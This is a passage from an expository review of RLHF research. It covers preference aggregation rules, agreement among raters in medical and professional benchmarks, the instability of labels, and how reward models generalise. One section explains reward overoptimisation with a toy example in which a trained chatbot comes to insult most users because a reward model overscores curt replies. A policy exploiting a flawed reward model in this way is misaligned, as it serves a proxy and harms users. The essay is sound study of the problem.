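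Miller avoids this by combining the lower and upper limits separately. His "endpoint rule" takes the p-th lowest of the lower limits and the q-th highest of the upper limits, where p and q are whole numbers fixed in advance. With p = q = 2, the three raters' standard runs from 2 to 5. A response at 3.5 is acceptable even though only one rater accepts it, because two raters would accept something gentler and two would accept something blunter. With p = q = 1, the standard runs from 1 to 6, the most tolerant result.

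He proves that endpoint rules are the only rules that satisfy four conditions:

- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which person holds which view.
- **Responsiveness.** If everybody's range widens or stays the same, the group's range must not shrink.
- **Continuity.** Small changes in people's limits make only small changes in the group's limits.
- **Ordinal neutrality.** Only the order of the options matters, not the distances between them.

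Endpoint rules also discourage lying, under a fairly natural assumption about what raters want. If everyone's limits were averaged, a rater who wanted gentler feedback could lower the average by reporting an extremely low limit, but under an endpoint rule she would gain nothing by exaggerating.

This is the most favourable result for anyone who wants to define a standard by agreement. Miller says that most legal applications have no objectively correct answer, so a community standard is just a systematic combination of subjective judgements. His rules also extend to new cases, because once the group has its limits, they apply to every response on the scale, including ones nobody has judged.

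However, the four conditions don't determine p and q, which decide how tolerant the standard is. In a community of a thousand people, one rule would allow feedback so harsh that only one person accepts it, and another would use the median limits. Somebody has to choose between them on grounds other than the individual judgements. The result also depends on having a single scale. In earlier work without such an ordering, Miller found conditions under which a group can forbid only what every member forbids, which in a large community means forbidding almost nothing. Feedback on a business plan varies in bluntness, accuracy and completeness, and a new response may be hard to place on any of these scales.

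### How a small error becomes a bad policy

Gölz and colleagues considered one prompt at a time and did not address how preferences carry over from one prompt to another. A reward model has to generalise across prompts, and developers usually check it by measuring its average error on responses like those in its training data. A low average error does not guarantee that a policy trained with the reward model will be good, because training changes which responses the policy produces.

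*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model of this. Suppose a chatbot gives useful feedback in 999 of 1,000 responses, and in the other it insults the bakery's name and ignores the revenue. Let the true value of a useful response be 0 and that of an insult be −1. The reward model scores useful responses correctly but gives insults +1, because it has learned to reward curtness. Its average squared error is only 0.004, since it is wrong about one response in 1,000.

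In this idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response x by a factor that grows with its score r(x), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(x)\, e^{\lambda r(x)}$$

Here λ is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty for drifting from the old policy is weaker.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Share of responses that are insults |
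|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 13% |
| 7 | 52% |
| 10 | 96% |

The reward model is the same in every row. Its error was harmless while insults were rare, but training made insults common because the reward model scored them too highly. Experiments on overoptimisation have found the same kind of decline in trained language models.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a general limit on the damage. They define regret as the shortfall from the policy that the developer would have obtained by training on the true values with the same drift penalty. Then

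$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\lambda}{2} \times C \times V$$

V measures the reward model's error on the labelled responses as the variance of the gap between true and learned scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change it. C, the coverage factor, is the largest ratio of how often the trained policy, the ideal policy or any policy in between produces a response to how often that response appears in the labelled data. In the example with λ = 10, insults make up 96% of the trained policy's responses but 0.1% of the old policy's. If the labelled responses came from the old policy, C is almost 1,000, and even a tiny V guarantees very little.

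The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the outcome may still be good when C is huge. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that it is sometimes bad. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that raters follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. As the number of comparisons grows, the standard estimate of the reward converges to the truth when its error is measured on the kinds of comparison in the data. Yet in some cases the policy that picks the highest-scoring response has an expected loss of at least 0.1, however many comparisons the developer collects. This can happen, for example, if raters compare two ordinary responses thousands of times and a third only once. If the third wins by luck, it may get the top score, and further comparisons of the other two will not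 correct this.

A large average error can also be harmless. Suppose raters like bakeries and give an extra point to every response about a bakery. A model trained on these ratings would score all of those responses too high, but it would still rank the responses to any one prompt correctly, and the policy only chooses among responses to the same prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on differences between responses to the same prompt removes errors of this kind. Training on differences can also make the estimates noisier, so it is not always better.

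### Conditions that restore a guarantee

The formula for regret suggests several remedies, one of which is to keep the pressure low. At λ = 5 the chatbot insults 13% of users instead of 96%, but lower pressure also reduces improvement where the reward model is right.

She can also be cautious about unfamiliar responses. Zhu and colleagues prove that a pessimistic method, which marks down responses that the data represent poorly, does have a guarantee. Its loss shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of comparisons, provided that the data cover good responses well enough. Under this method, the response that won its only comparison would lose most of its score. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty in InstructGPT's training served a similar purpose. However, pessimism also marks down new responses that really are better.

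Or she can label responses that the trained policy is likely to give. Dandapanthula and colleagues propose choosing responses to label in proportion to the highest probability that any plausible trained policy would give them. They prove that this minimises the worst-case coverage factor. Suppose there are 100 different insults, which together still make up one response in 1,000. By their formulas, about 1,500 labels chosen this way would be enough to find and correct every insult, with 95% confidence. If she labelled 70,000 ordinary responses instead, the chatbot trained at λ = 10 would still insult most of its users, again with 95% confidence.

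These figures come from a model in which a label corrects only the response it is attached to. A real reward model would probably learn something about other insults from the first few labelled ones, so the contrast may be smaller. The method also assumes that the true values lie within a set distance of the current reward model's scores, and Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that developers typically cannot verify this. On an unfamiliar kind of request, the developer doesn't know how far the scores are from the true values.

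### What has to be measured

A developer can easily estimate some of the quantities in these theorems. A language model assigns a probability to every response, so she can calculate how much more likely the trained policy is to write a given response than the old policy. She can also look for cycles by having the same raters compare every pair among three responses.

Rater accuracy is harder to measure. She needs questions with known answers, including deceptive ones like the well-presented plans, because an average over easy questions hides errors that all the raters share. AI judges need the same check, since they may share errors with one another.

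A developer can estimate a reward model's error on new responses only if somebody judges those responses. The theorems take the true values as given, so the developer still has to decide whether contractors or loan officers should supply them.

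## Measurements of agreement among evaluators

A developer can measure agreement by giving several evaluators the same item and counting how often their verdicts match. Researchers have done this with contractors, doctors and other professionals. Agreement ranged from not much better than chance to almost unanimous, and much of the difference seems to come from what the evaluators were judging.

### From contractors to professionals

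In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that the labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who had produced none of that data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project had agreed 73% of the time. The second group came from the same vendors as the first but had not taken the screening test that the first group passed, so screening did not obviously increase agreement. Both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. This is mild evidence that the model had learned more than the quirks of its own raters, though raters from other vendors would have been a stronger test.

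Later studies used professionals. For *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI on real work tasks, OpenAI asked experts to compare unlabelled pieces of work from their own occupation. Each comparison took over an hour on average, yet the experts agreed with one another only 71% of the time. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time. These tasks are probably harder to judge than most chatbot prompts, so the experts may have agreed more often than contractors would have on the same work.

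In OpenAI's HealthBench, a test of medical answers, physicians make a narrower judgement about whether a response meets a written criterion, for example about referring a patient to emergency care. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, most of which had only two or three graders.

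Raters can agree almost perfectly when the criteria are narrow. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8% of the time. Agreement is much lower when raters give partial credit. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that two people independently scoring the same answer came within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time.

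The business study also found that people agree more readily about what is acceptable than about what they would have done themselves. When experts wrote their own marking schemes, the schemes averaged 10.7 criteria and differed in length by an average of 3.6 criteria. But when the researchers showed experts an automatically generated scheme, all of them rated it acceptable or mainly acceptable.

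### Correcting for chance

Two raters who toss coins agree half the time. If a response passes most criteria, two raters who both tick "pass" without reading will agree even more often. Chance-corrected measures, usually called kappa, allow for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. In *MKA*, an automated grader agreed with human raters 96.2% of the time. Both passed roughly 70% of criteria, so chance alone would produce 57.6% agreement, which gives a kappa of 0.91.

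Correcting for chance agreement greatly lowers the HealthBench figure. The physicians judged that responses met the criterion 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. They actually agreed about 78% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.38.

HealthBench uses another measure, macro-F1, as does *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test. Macro-F1 treats one grader's verdicts as the target, scores another grader separately on "met" and "not met", and averages the two scores with equal weight. A grader who always answered "met" would match 77% of HealthBench's verdicts but get a macro-F1 of only 0.43, because she would never identify a failure. Macro-F1 corrects for uneven label frequencies, but not for chance in the way kappa does. Borgohain and Mariathas cite HealthBench's own range of 55% to 75% for agreement, both between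 physicians and between physicians and an AI grader.

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) give chance-corrected figures for two public preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They use a weighted kappa, which gives more weight to larger disagreements about how much better one response is than the other. In the table below, figures marked "about" are calculated from the raw rates using the formula above, assuming two possible answers per comparison and ignoring ties.

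| Evaluators | What they judged | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT's training labellers | Which response is better | 72.6% | about 0.45 |
| InstructGPT's held-out labellers | Which response is better | 77.3% | about 0.55 |
| Professionals in *GDPval* | Which piece of work is better | 71% | about 0.42 |
| HealthBench's physicians | Whether a response meets a criterion | about 78% | about 0.38 |
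| MultiPref's raters | Which response is better, and by how much | – | 0.27 |
| HelpSteer2's raters | Which response is better, and by how much | – | 0.39 |
| Raters in *MKA* | Whether work passes a criterion | 99.8% | 0.996 |

The rows are only roughly comparable because the tasks and the versions of kappa differ. Except in *MKA*, agreement among evaluators is typically between a quarter and a little over half of the way from chance to perfect.

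### What divides physicians

Borgohain and Mariathas found little sign that a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians caused the disagreements in HealthBench. Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and removing the votes of seven outliers barely changed the rate of disagreement. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8%, which varied from case to case.

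Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad responses and split on borderline ones. This is partly true by construction, because Borgohain and Mariathas measured quality by the physicians' own votes, so a response that split the votes evenly counted as borderline. When the researchers left out each physician's vote in turn before estimating quality, the pattern remained but explained only 3% of the variation.

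The odds of disagreement were also about two and a half times as high when a prompt was ambiguous or left out relevant context, but this too explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The odds did not rise when the medicine itself was uncertain, perhaps because physicians can agree that a response should admit uncertainty even when they would treat the patient differently.

Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict which cases would split the physicians. Their best method used features such as length and wording. Given one split case and one unanimous case, it identified the split case 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model that represented the full text did no better than guessing. So even with tens of thousands of earlier verdicts, it is hard to predict whether physicians would agree about a new case.

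### Why raters prefer different responses

Zhang and colleagues examined individual raters' labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 that had previously been released only in combined form. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs, with four raters each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000, with three to five raters who scored each response from 1 to 5. A pair counted as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

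The researchers read samples of these pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. One pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | Example of the choice | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, describe one or start acting as one | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
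| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two kinds of hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in nonsense verse | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat with different technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list ways of physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Attempt a garbled sum or say that it can't be evaluated | 4% | 4% |
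| Complying or refusing | Help design a game about overthrowing the US government, or decline | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | Two ways of rejecting a loaded question about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Two different algorithms offered for the same mathematical problem | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. The table supports this tentatively, because the researchers inferred the causes themselves and collected no new judgements from the raters. Someone who chose the 356-word answer about necklaces, for example, may have liked one suggestion in it and not cared about the length. When three of the researchers independently labelled the same pairs, their kappa was just under 0.6.

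The causes of disagreement also call for different responses. If two raters read the database prompt differently, they may agree completely about what each reading requires, and the model could ask the user which one she meant. If they want different amounts of detail, neither is wrong. But if one rater notices a false statement and three miss it, the majority is wrong, and using their label rewards the false statement.

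Zhang and colleagues then tested whether reward models are less confident when raters disagree. They trained a model on MultiPref's majority labels and measured how confidently it predicted that raters would prefer the response it scored higher. Its average confidence was 79% on pairs where no rater rejected the majority's choice, 80% on diverging pairs, and 82% on pairs where raters had strong preferences in opposite directions.

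Training on every individual label instead of the majority label lowered the model's confidence to 67% on pairs where raters agreed and 66% on pairs where they diverged. The model still hardly distinguished a split from a consensus, although its confidence should be about 50% on a pair that splits four raters evenly. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem in language models used as judges, which regularly picked a winner where people disagreed. Such judges can penalise a model for asking what the user meant, even when asking was sensible.

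### When principles conflict or are silent

Giving raters written principles might reduce disagreement. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, studied how much such principles would settle in two safety datasets, Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. They took 21 principles from an earlier public consultation, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and had the language model GPT-4o decide which of two responses each principle favoured, if either.

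The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs of responses. For example, a principle of helpfulness might favour telling someone to take an aspirin, while a principle of referring people to experts favours telling him to see a doctor. On the other pairs, the principles that favoured a response all favoured the same one, or no principle favoured either. Buyl and colleagues use "alignment discretion" to mean the freedom raters have when principles conflict or when none favours either response.

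Even when the principles favoured one response without conflict, raters chose the other response 28.9% of the time in HH-RLHF. In PKU-SafeRLHF, they did so between 14% and 20% of the time, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary.

That word is too strong for this evidence. The raters never received the 21 principles, and Anthropic had largely let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what was helpful or harmful. A rater could have had a good reason that the principles didn't cover. GPT-4o may also have misread some responses, and its near-perfect agreement with the principles means little because GPT-4o also did the judging. The result shows that a developer can't assume raters applied a set of principles just because few people would object to them.

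When principles conflicted, raters in HH-RLHF most often favoured rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful and protecting free speech usually lost, as expected in data about avoiding harm. No principle won every time. Reward models trained on the labels learned this ranking fairly well, ordering 14% to 21% of pairs of principles differently from the raters. Language models trained against those reward models ordered 44% to 71% of pairs differently, but they had differed almost as much before the training, which seems to have left their ranking mostly unchanged. However, Buyl and colleagues measured the language models' ranking by asking them which response was better, so the models' own writing might fit the raters' priorities more closely.

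### Countries and groups

InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors could have agreed perfectly and still have had different preferences from people elsewhere. Researchers have since built larger datasets that let them look for such differences. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) contains ratings from 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers, including samples that match the UK and US censuses. It deliberately covers value-laden and culturally controversial questions and links each rating to a profile of the rater. *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a competing dataset, criticises PRISM for leaning heavily towards Western countries and lacking diversity of values. Recruiting only English speakers would tend to have that effect.

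The Community Alignment dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), adds Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi, and 66% of its comparisons are not in English. The typical rater completed 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. *PLURAL* kept only the prompts that users had written themselves, which left 53,988 rows of this data from India and 32,648 from Brazil.

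Even with many ratings from two countries, an apparent difference in preferences could come from the topics raters discussed with the model. If Brazilian raters choose warmer responses than French raters do, for example, the two groups may have talked about different things. Community Alignment reduces this problem because at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, a kind of overlap that earlier preference datasets lacked. The overlap also lets a researcher check whether two Brazilians agree with each other more often than a Brazilian agrees with a French rater. If they don't, a developer can infer little from nationality about what a particular user wants, even if the national averages differ.

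The most direct comparison of groups is in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study of everyday advice. The 550 participants, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose between two ways of handling a dilemma. People in England and the US both chose the more assertive action 49% of the time and the more empathetic one 42% of the time. Men and women differed by no more than two percentage points on any trait. Raters under 35 chose the more empathetic action 47% of the time, compared with 41% or 42% for older raters.

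These averages suggest that the groups have similar tendencies, but they don't show that the groups agree. English and American raters could each choose empathy 42% of the time but in different dilemmas. Comparing England with the US is also a poor test of cultural difference, so the result gives no reason to expect the same similarity between countries such as England and India.

### Advice on questions that divide people

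Taubenfeld and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models give the advice people would give. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 dilemmas and had ten people judge each one. They then asked 25 models, all older than the best models of late 2026, for advice on each dilemma 20 times.

In one dilemma, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland but has not checked her savings or her work schedule. All ten raters thought she should wait, but the model Grok 4 told her to book. In another, a manager fears layoffs as much as his team does. Nine in ten raters thought he should hide his fear, but Claude Sonnet 4 advised him to admit it.

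Models matched people's choices less well when people agreed less with one another. Where at least 80% but fewer than 90% of raters chose the same action, the larger models sided with the majority a little over 80% of the time, and many small models did hardly better than chance. Where raters split evenly, a model still gave the same advice in more than 91% of its answers to a given dilemma, on average. Models from ten families also tended to recommend the same action as one another, with agreement never below 83%.

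Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. If the public is evenly divided, a model that always gives the same advice is 50 percentage points away from it, whichever action the model picks. If the public is unanimous, the gap is either zero or 100 points. The gap on divisive questions therefore measures how rarely the model varies its advice, and it would be just as large if the advice were excellent. The researchers also told the models to recommend exactly one action, which ruled out answers noting that sensible people disagree.

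Ten raters are also a small sample. If the whole population were evenly split on a dilemma, ten people picked at random would still split at least eight to two about 11% of the time. Some of the majorities that models failed to match may therefore have arisen by chance. All ten would agree only about 0.2% of the time, so the advice to book the trip to Iceland is better evidence of a real departure from what people think.

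If actual consensus defines correct advice, an evenly divided dilemma has no correct advice, and the definition gives no reason to object to a model that steers millions of people toward the same answer. Taubenfeld and colleagues don't argue that a chatbot should imitate the public by giving each answer to half its users.

### Whether the answers are stable

Raters have to choose an answer even when they have no opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that developers should find out whether labels express preferences before deciding how to combine them. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that people asked the same political question at different times often gave answers that were only weakly related.

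They divide raters' answers into four kinds:

- **Non-attitudes.** The rater has no preference and answers because the task requires it. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- **Constructed preferences.** The rater forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out. One person gave a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.
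- **Measurement artefacts.** The answer reflects confusion or carelessness. A response that merely repeated the user's question got 47 from a rater who on another occasion gave it 1.
- **Genuine preferences.** The rater has a real view, though it may not be fully settled.

Ghafouri and colleagues propose distinguishing genuine preferences from other responses by repeating the question. A rater with a genuine preference should give similar answers at different times, with different wordings and with the responses in a different order. Her answers to related questions should also be consistent. These tests would miss a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" when the developer means "informative", because her answers would be consistent. To detect the misunderstanding, the developer would need to interview her or compare how different groups use the word.

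The researchers applied the first test to PRISM and found 44 cases in which one person's ratings of identical responses from the same model differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artefacts and one case (2%) as a genuine but unsettled preference.

The researchers picked these 44 cases because the ratings conflicted, so the percentages cannot be generalised to all preference labels, and they do not show that 57% of such labels are meaningless. The classification also depends on the researchers' view that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. That is plausible, but a person who saw the greeting beside a warmer one might reasonably have marked it down.

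How often raters contradict themselves is harder to establish. Ghafouri and colleagues report a conflict in 136 of 683 similar pairs from PRISM (19.9%), but the two responses were not identical in more than half of those 136. In an appendix, they report a rate of about 55% for a much larger set of pairs. Neither figure measures how often people change their minds about exactly the same thing.

A test of whether wording affects ratings used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Across three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, a person's ratings of the two versions differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. The largest difference was in a pair about bypassing a nuclear reactor's safety systems, where one person rated one version 100 and the other 0. That pair may not be equivalent, since one version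 mentions ignoring alarms and the other mentions maximising power output. Ratings were much more consistent for a harmless pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, where only 5% differed by more than 30 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many preference labels are sound, particularly when one response is clearly better than the other. They also accept that a weak preference can be worth learning from, such as when someone chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They worry about questions of harm, politics and emotional support, where developers most want to know people's values but people are least likely to have settled answers.

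### Removing inconsistent raters

Unstable answers in PluriHarms did not cancel out the way random ones would tend to in a large sample. The more consistent half of raters scored prompts about 13 points higher for harm, on average, than the less consistent half. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

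Whether this removes noise or dissent depends on what "inconsistent" means, and here people can be inconsistent without contradicting themselves. The researchers sorted prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied in random groups of that person's ratings. If someone rates one prompt about self-harm 90 because it asks for methods, and another 10 because it asks how to help a friend, her ratings vary widely within the theme. She looks inconsistent by this measure, although she may have judged both prompts carefully and would give the same ratings next week.

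The raters the filter removes are also more permissive on average, so the remaining group will call more prompts harmful. This improves the verdicts if the permissive raters were answering carelessly. But if they were distinguishing dangerous requests from merely alarming ones, the filter has excluded a reasonable minority and made the stricter raters' view look like a consensus.

In the simulation behind this result, described in an appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and took the majority verdict. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters reversed the verdict on 17 prompts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Since keeping the less consistent raters also changed verdicts, a reversal alone does not show that the filter corrected a mistake. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open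 question whether such filtering produces better reward models.

Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish errors, such as a misread instruction or a mistaken click, from legitimate differences in perspective, and argue that developers should preserve the differences as valuable in themselves. They object to datasets that merge several labels into one or, as HelpSteer2 did at first, leave out the samples on which raters disagreed most. Leaving those samples out would make readers of the published data overestimate consensus. They recommend releasing each person's labels and, where a single decision is unavoidable, recording the minority's reasons, as courts do with dissenting opinions.

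They acknowledge that telling errors from real differences is hard in practice, and their principle does not determine which ratings of "Hello" to preserve. Repeating a question to the same person would help with both problems. A rater who calls the same prompt harmless both times, when asked a week apart and in different words, is dissenting. If her answers keep changing, she probably has no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating a small share of items would add 5% to 10% to the cost of labelling, which seems worth paying to avoid discarding answers that reflect real differences.

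### Agreement and correctness

Agreement studies can put a lower limit on error. If a yes-or-no question has a correct answer and two raters disagree about it, one of them is wrong, so the average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. HealthBench's physicians disagreed in about 22% of cases. If there is a correct answer about whether each response met its criterion, at least about 11% of their judgements were wrong. The same calculation gives a minimum of 14.5% for the professionals in GDPval.

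Agreement among raters sets no upper limit on their error rate, because they can share a mistake. Developers often validate AI judges by showing that they agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. An AI judge could pass that test by making the same mistakes as people, or by learning to reproduce answers that nobody meant.

A developer can also raise agreement without getting closer to a good standard, by giving raters a specific criterion to check. Raters would agree almost perfectly about whether a medical response mentions a follow-up appointment, but this would not mean they agree that a good response has to mention one. If the person who wrote the criterion was wrong to require it, the raters would repeat the mistake almost unanimously.

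Low agreement is just as ambiguous. Two physicians may disagree because they don't know the patient's age, and there may be a right answer that neither has enough information to find. Two people who disagree about verse recipes for refried beans probably have all the information they need and differ only in taste. If actual consensus makes behaviour correct, the reason for a disagreement doesn't matter. On that view, since raters diverged on 39% of MultiPref's pairs, the standard is missing or disputed for a large share of ordinary requests.

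The finding that missing context more than doubles the odds of disagreement matters to anyone who appeals to idealised consensus, because it suggests that better information would bring some physicians to agree. But the finding comes from comparing different prompts, and missing context accounts for little of the disagreement overall. A direct test would give the same physicians the missing details and ask them to judge the same responses again.

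## Experiments on reward models with new prompts, responses and raters

Raters agree only partly, but a reward model could still learn what they agree on and apply it to cases that none of them has judged. Researchers usually test this by measuring accuracy, the share of preference pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the rater preferred; guessing would score 50%. Accuracy falls much more on some kinds of unfamiliar pairs than on others.

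### New raters from the same pool

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues divided InstructGPT's labellers into five groups. They trained reward models on the labels of four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each group in turn. The models correctly predicted about 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the group left out. The first figure is close to the 72.6% rate at which labellers agreed with one another, though a model that always predicted the majority's choice could score higher than 72.6%.

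A loss of about three points suggests that the reward models had learned mostly what the labellers had in common. But the labellers already had a lot in common, because OpenAI had hired them for the same job, given them the same instructions and put them through the same screening test, which partly measured how well their rankings matched those of OpenAI's own researchers. The result is good evidence that the model would predict the choices of another contractor of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it would predict how bank loan officers would judge feedback on a business plan.

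### New prompts and new responses

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) changed prompts and responses separately. They took a public reward model that scored English summaries of online posts, and machine-translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They kept the original labels, assuming that the better summary in English would still be better after translation.

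They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, for example, it is right about 80% of the time.

| Text in translation | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Posts only | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Summaries only | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts did. One likely reason is that both responses in a pair share a prompt, so changing the prompt may shift both scores by a similar amount without changing their order. Translation errors may also account for some of the loss, because the original label was no longer correct if the software garbled the better summary.

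In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words in the summaries. When they changed the summaries slightly, the reward model's accuracy fell faster than its confidence, which left it overconfident. When they changed them heavily, confidence fell too, and the model was better calibrated than on ordinary text. This is a problem for RLHF because a policy moves away from familiar responses gradually during training, so it passes through the range where the reward model was overconfident.

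Scrambling the prompts had surprisingly little effect, even when only random words remained. Checking whether a summary is faithful to a post requires reading the post, so the model must have scored the summaries largely on their own features, such as length or style.

A developer might want to detect unfamiliar cases and send them to people. LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector that treats a pair as unfamiliar if both responses get low scores. Given one ordinary pair and one with translated summaries, it picked out the translated pair about 73% of the time. For translated posts, it did so 63% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

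These results come from one small model and one kind of task, and translated or scrambled text is not much like a new kind of request, such as one to speak as a dead relative. The results are still useful because the standard stayed the same by design, so apart from translation errors, the losses show that the reward model failed to apply that standard to the changed text.

### Two kinds of reward model

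A policy trained by direct preference optimisation never had a separate reward model, but it still provides a way to score responses. The score of response y to prompt x is

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where π is the probability that the trained policy gives to the response, π_ref is its probability before this training, and β is a constant. A response therefore scores highly if training made it much more likely. Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and call the ordinary kind, which outputs a score directly, explicit.

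Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit and implicit reward models from the same three language models. They trained each reward model on one of three preference datasets and tested it on five others. On familiar data, the two kinds performed about equally, with the explicit model ahead in 52% of comparisons. On new datasets, the explicit model was ahead more than 90% of the time, and the implicit model trailed by three percentage points on average and seven at most.

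Both kinds of reward model lost much more than three points of accuracy on new data. The explicit models' accuracy, averaged over all combinations of language model and training set, fell from about 77% to 66%. The choice between the two kinds still affected the resulting chatbot. Lin and colleagues used each kind to train a small chatbot further. After an adjustment for length, judges preferred its answers to GPT-4's 13.9% of the time with the explicit model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

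Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, traced the difference to wording. They took prompts asking whether a model agreed with a statement, wrote four replies that agreed and four that disagreed, and trained both kinds of reward model to prefer agreement. Both learned these replies perfectly. On reworded replies with the same meaning, the explicit models were still right every time, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

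An explicit reward model computes its score from the language model's internal representation of the whole response, and responses with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An implicit reward model's score depends on the probability of the exact words. Making one wording more likely can reduce the probability of other words that would fit in the same place, which are often synonyms. Training the model to prefer "I agree" can therefore lower the score of another way of agreeing.

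Razin and colleagues also tested the rival explanation that implicit models do worse because they have to learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are much harder to find than to check. The implicit models recognised correct routes 99% of the time, slightly more often than the explicit ones, although they could not produce a single correct route.

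In a larger test on ordinary chat data, explicit models usually did better when the researchers had paraphrased or translated the responses. On maths and code, both new subjects for these models, implicit models did as well or better. So implicit models seem to be weak specifically when the wording changes. That would fit the earlier results if the five new datasets, mostly chat and summaries, differed from the training data more in wording than in subject.

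The paraphrase experiment is a practical case of Kripke's problem about plus and quus. Two models trained on identical labels matched all of them but gave opposite verdicts on a reworded reply. The labels were compatible with both verdicts, and a technical choice about how to compute the score determined which one each model gave. A developer who tested only on familiar replies would not have noticed this difference.

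### Moving between preference datasets

Real requests differ from training data in many ways at once. Le, Cao and colleagues studied this in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), using six preference datasets. Three are about helpfulness: Anthropic Helpful (part of HH-RLHF), HelpSteer3 (the successor to HelpSteer2) and UltraFeedback (labelled by GPT-4). The other three, Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, are about avoiding harm. The researchers trained each reward model on one dataset and tested it, without further training, on unseen pairs from the same dataset and on the other two in its category. They used two families of language model, Llama and Qwen, and averaged each result over three runs.

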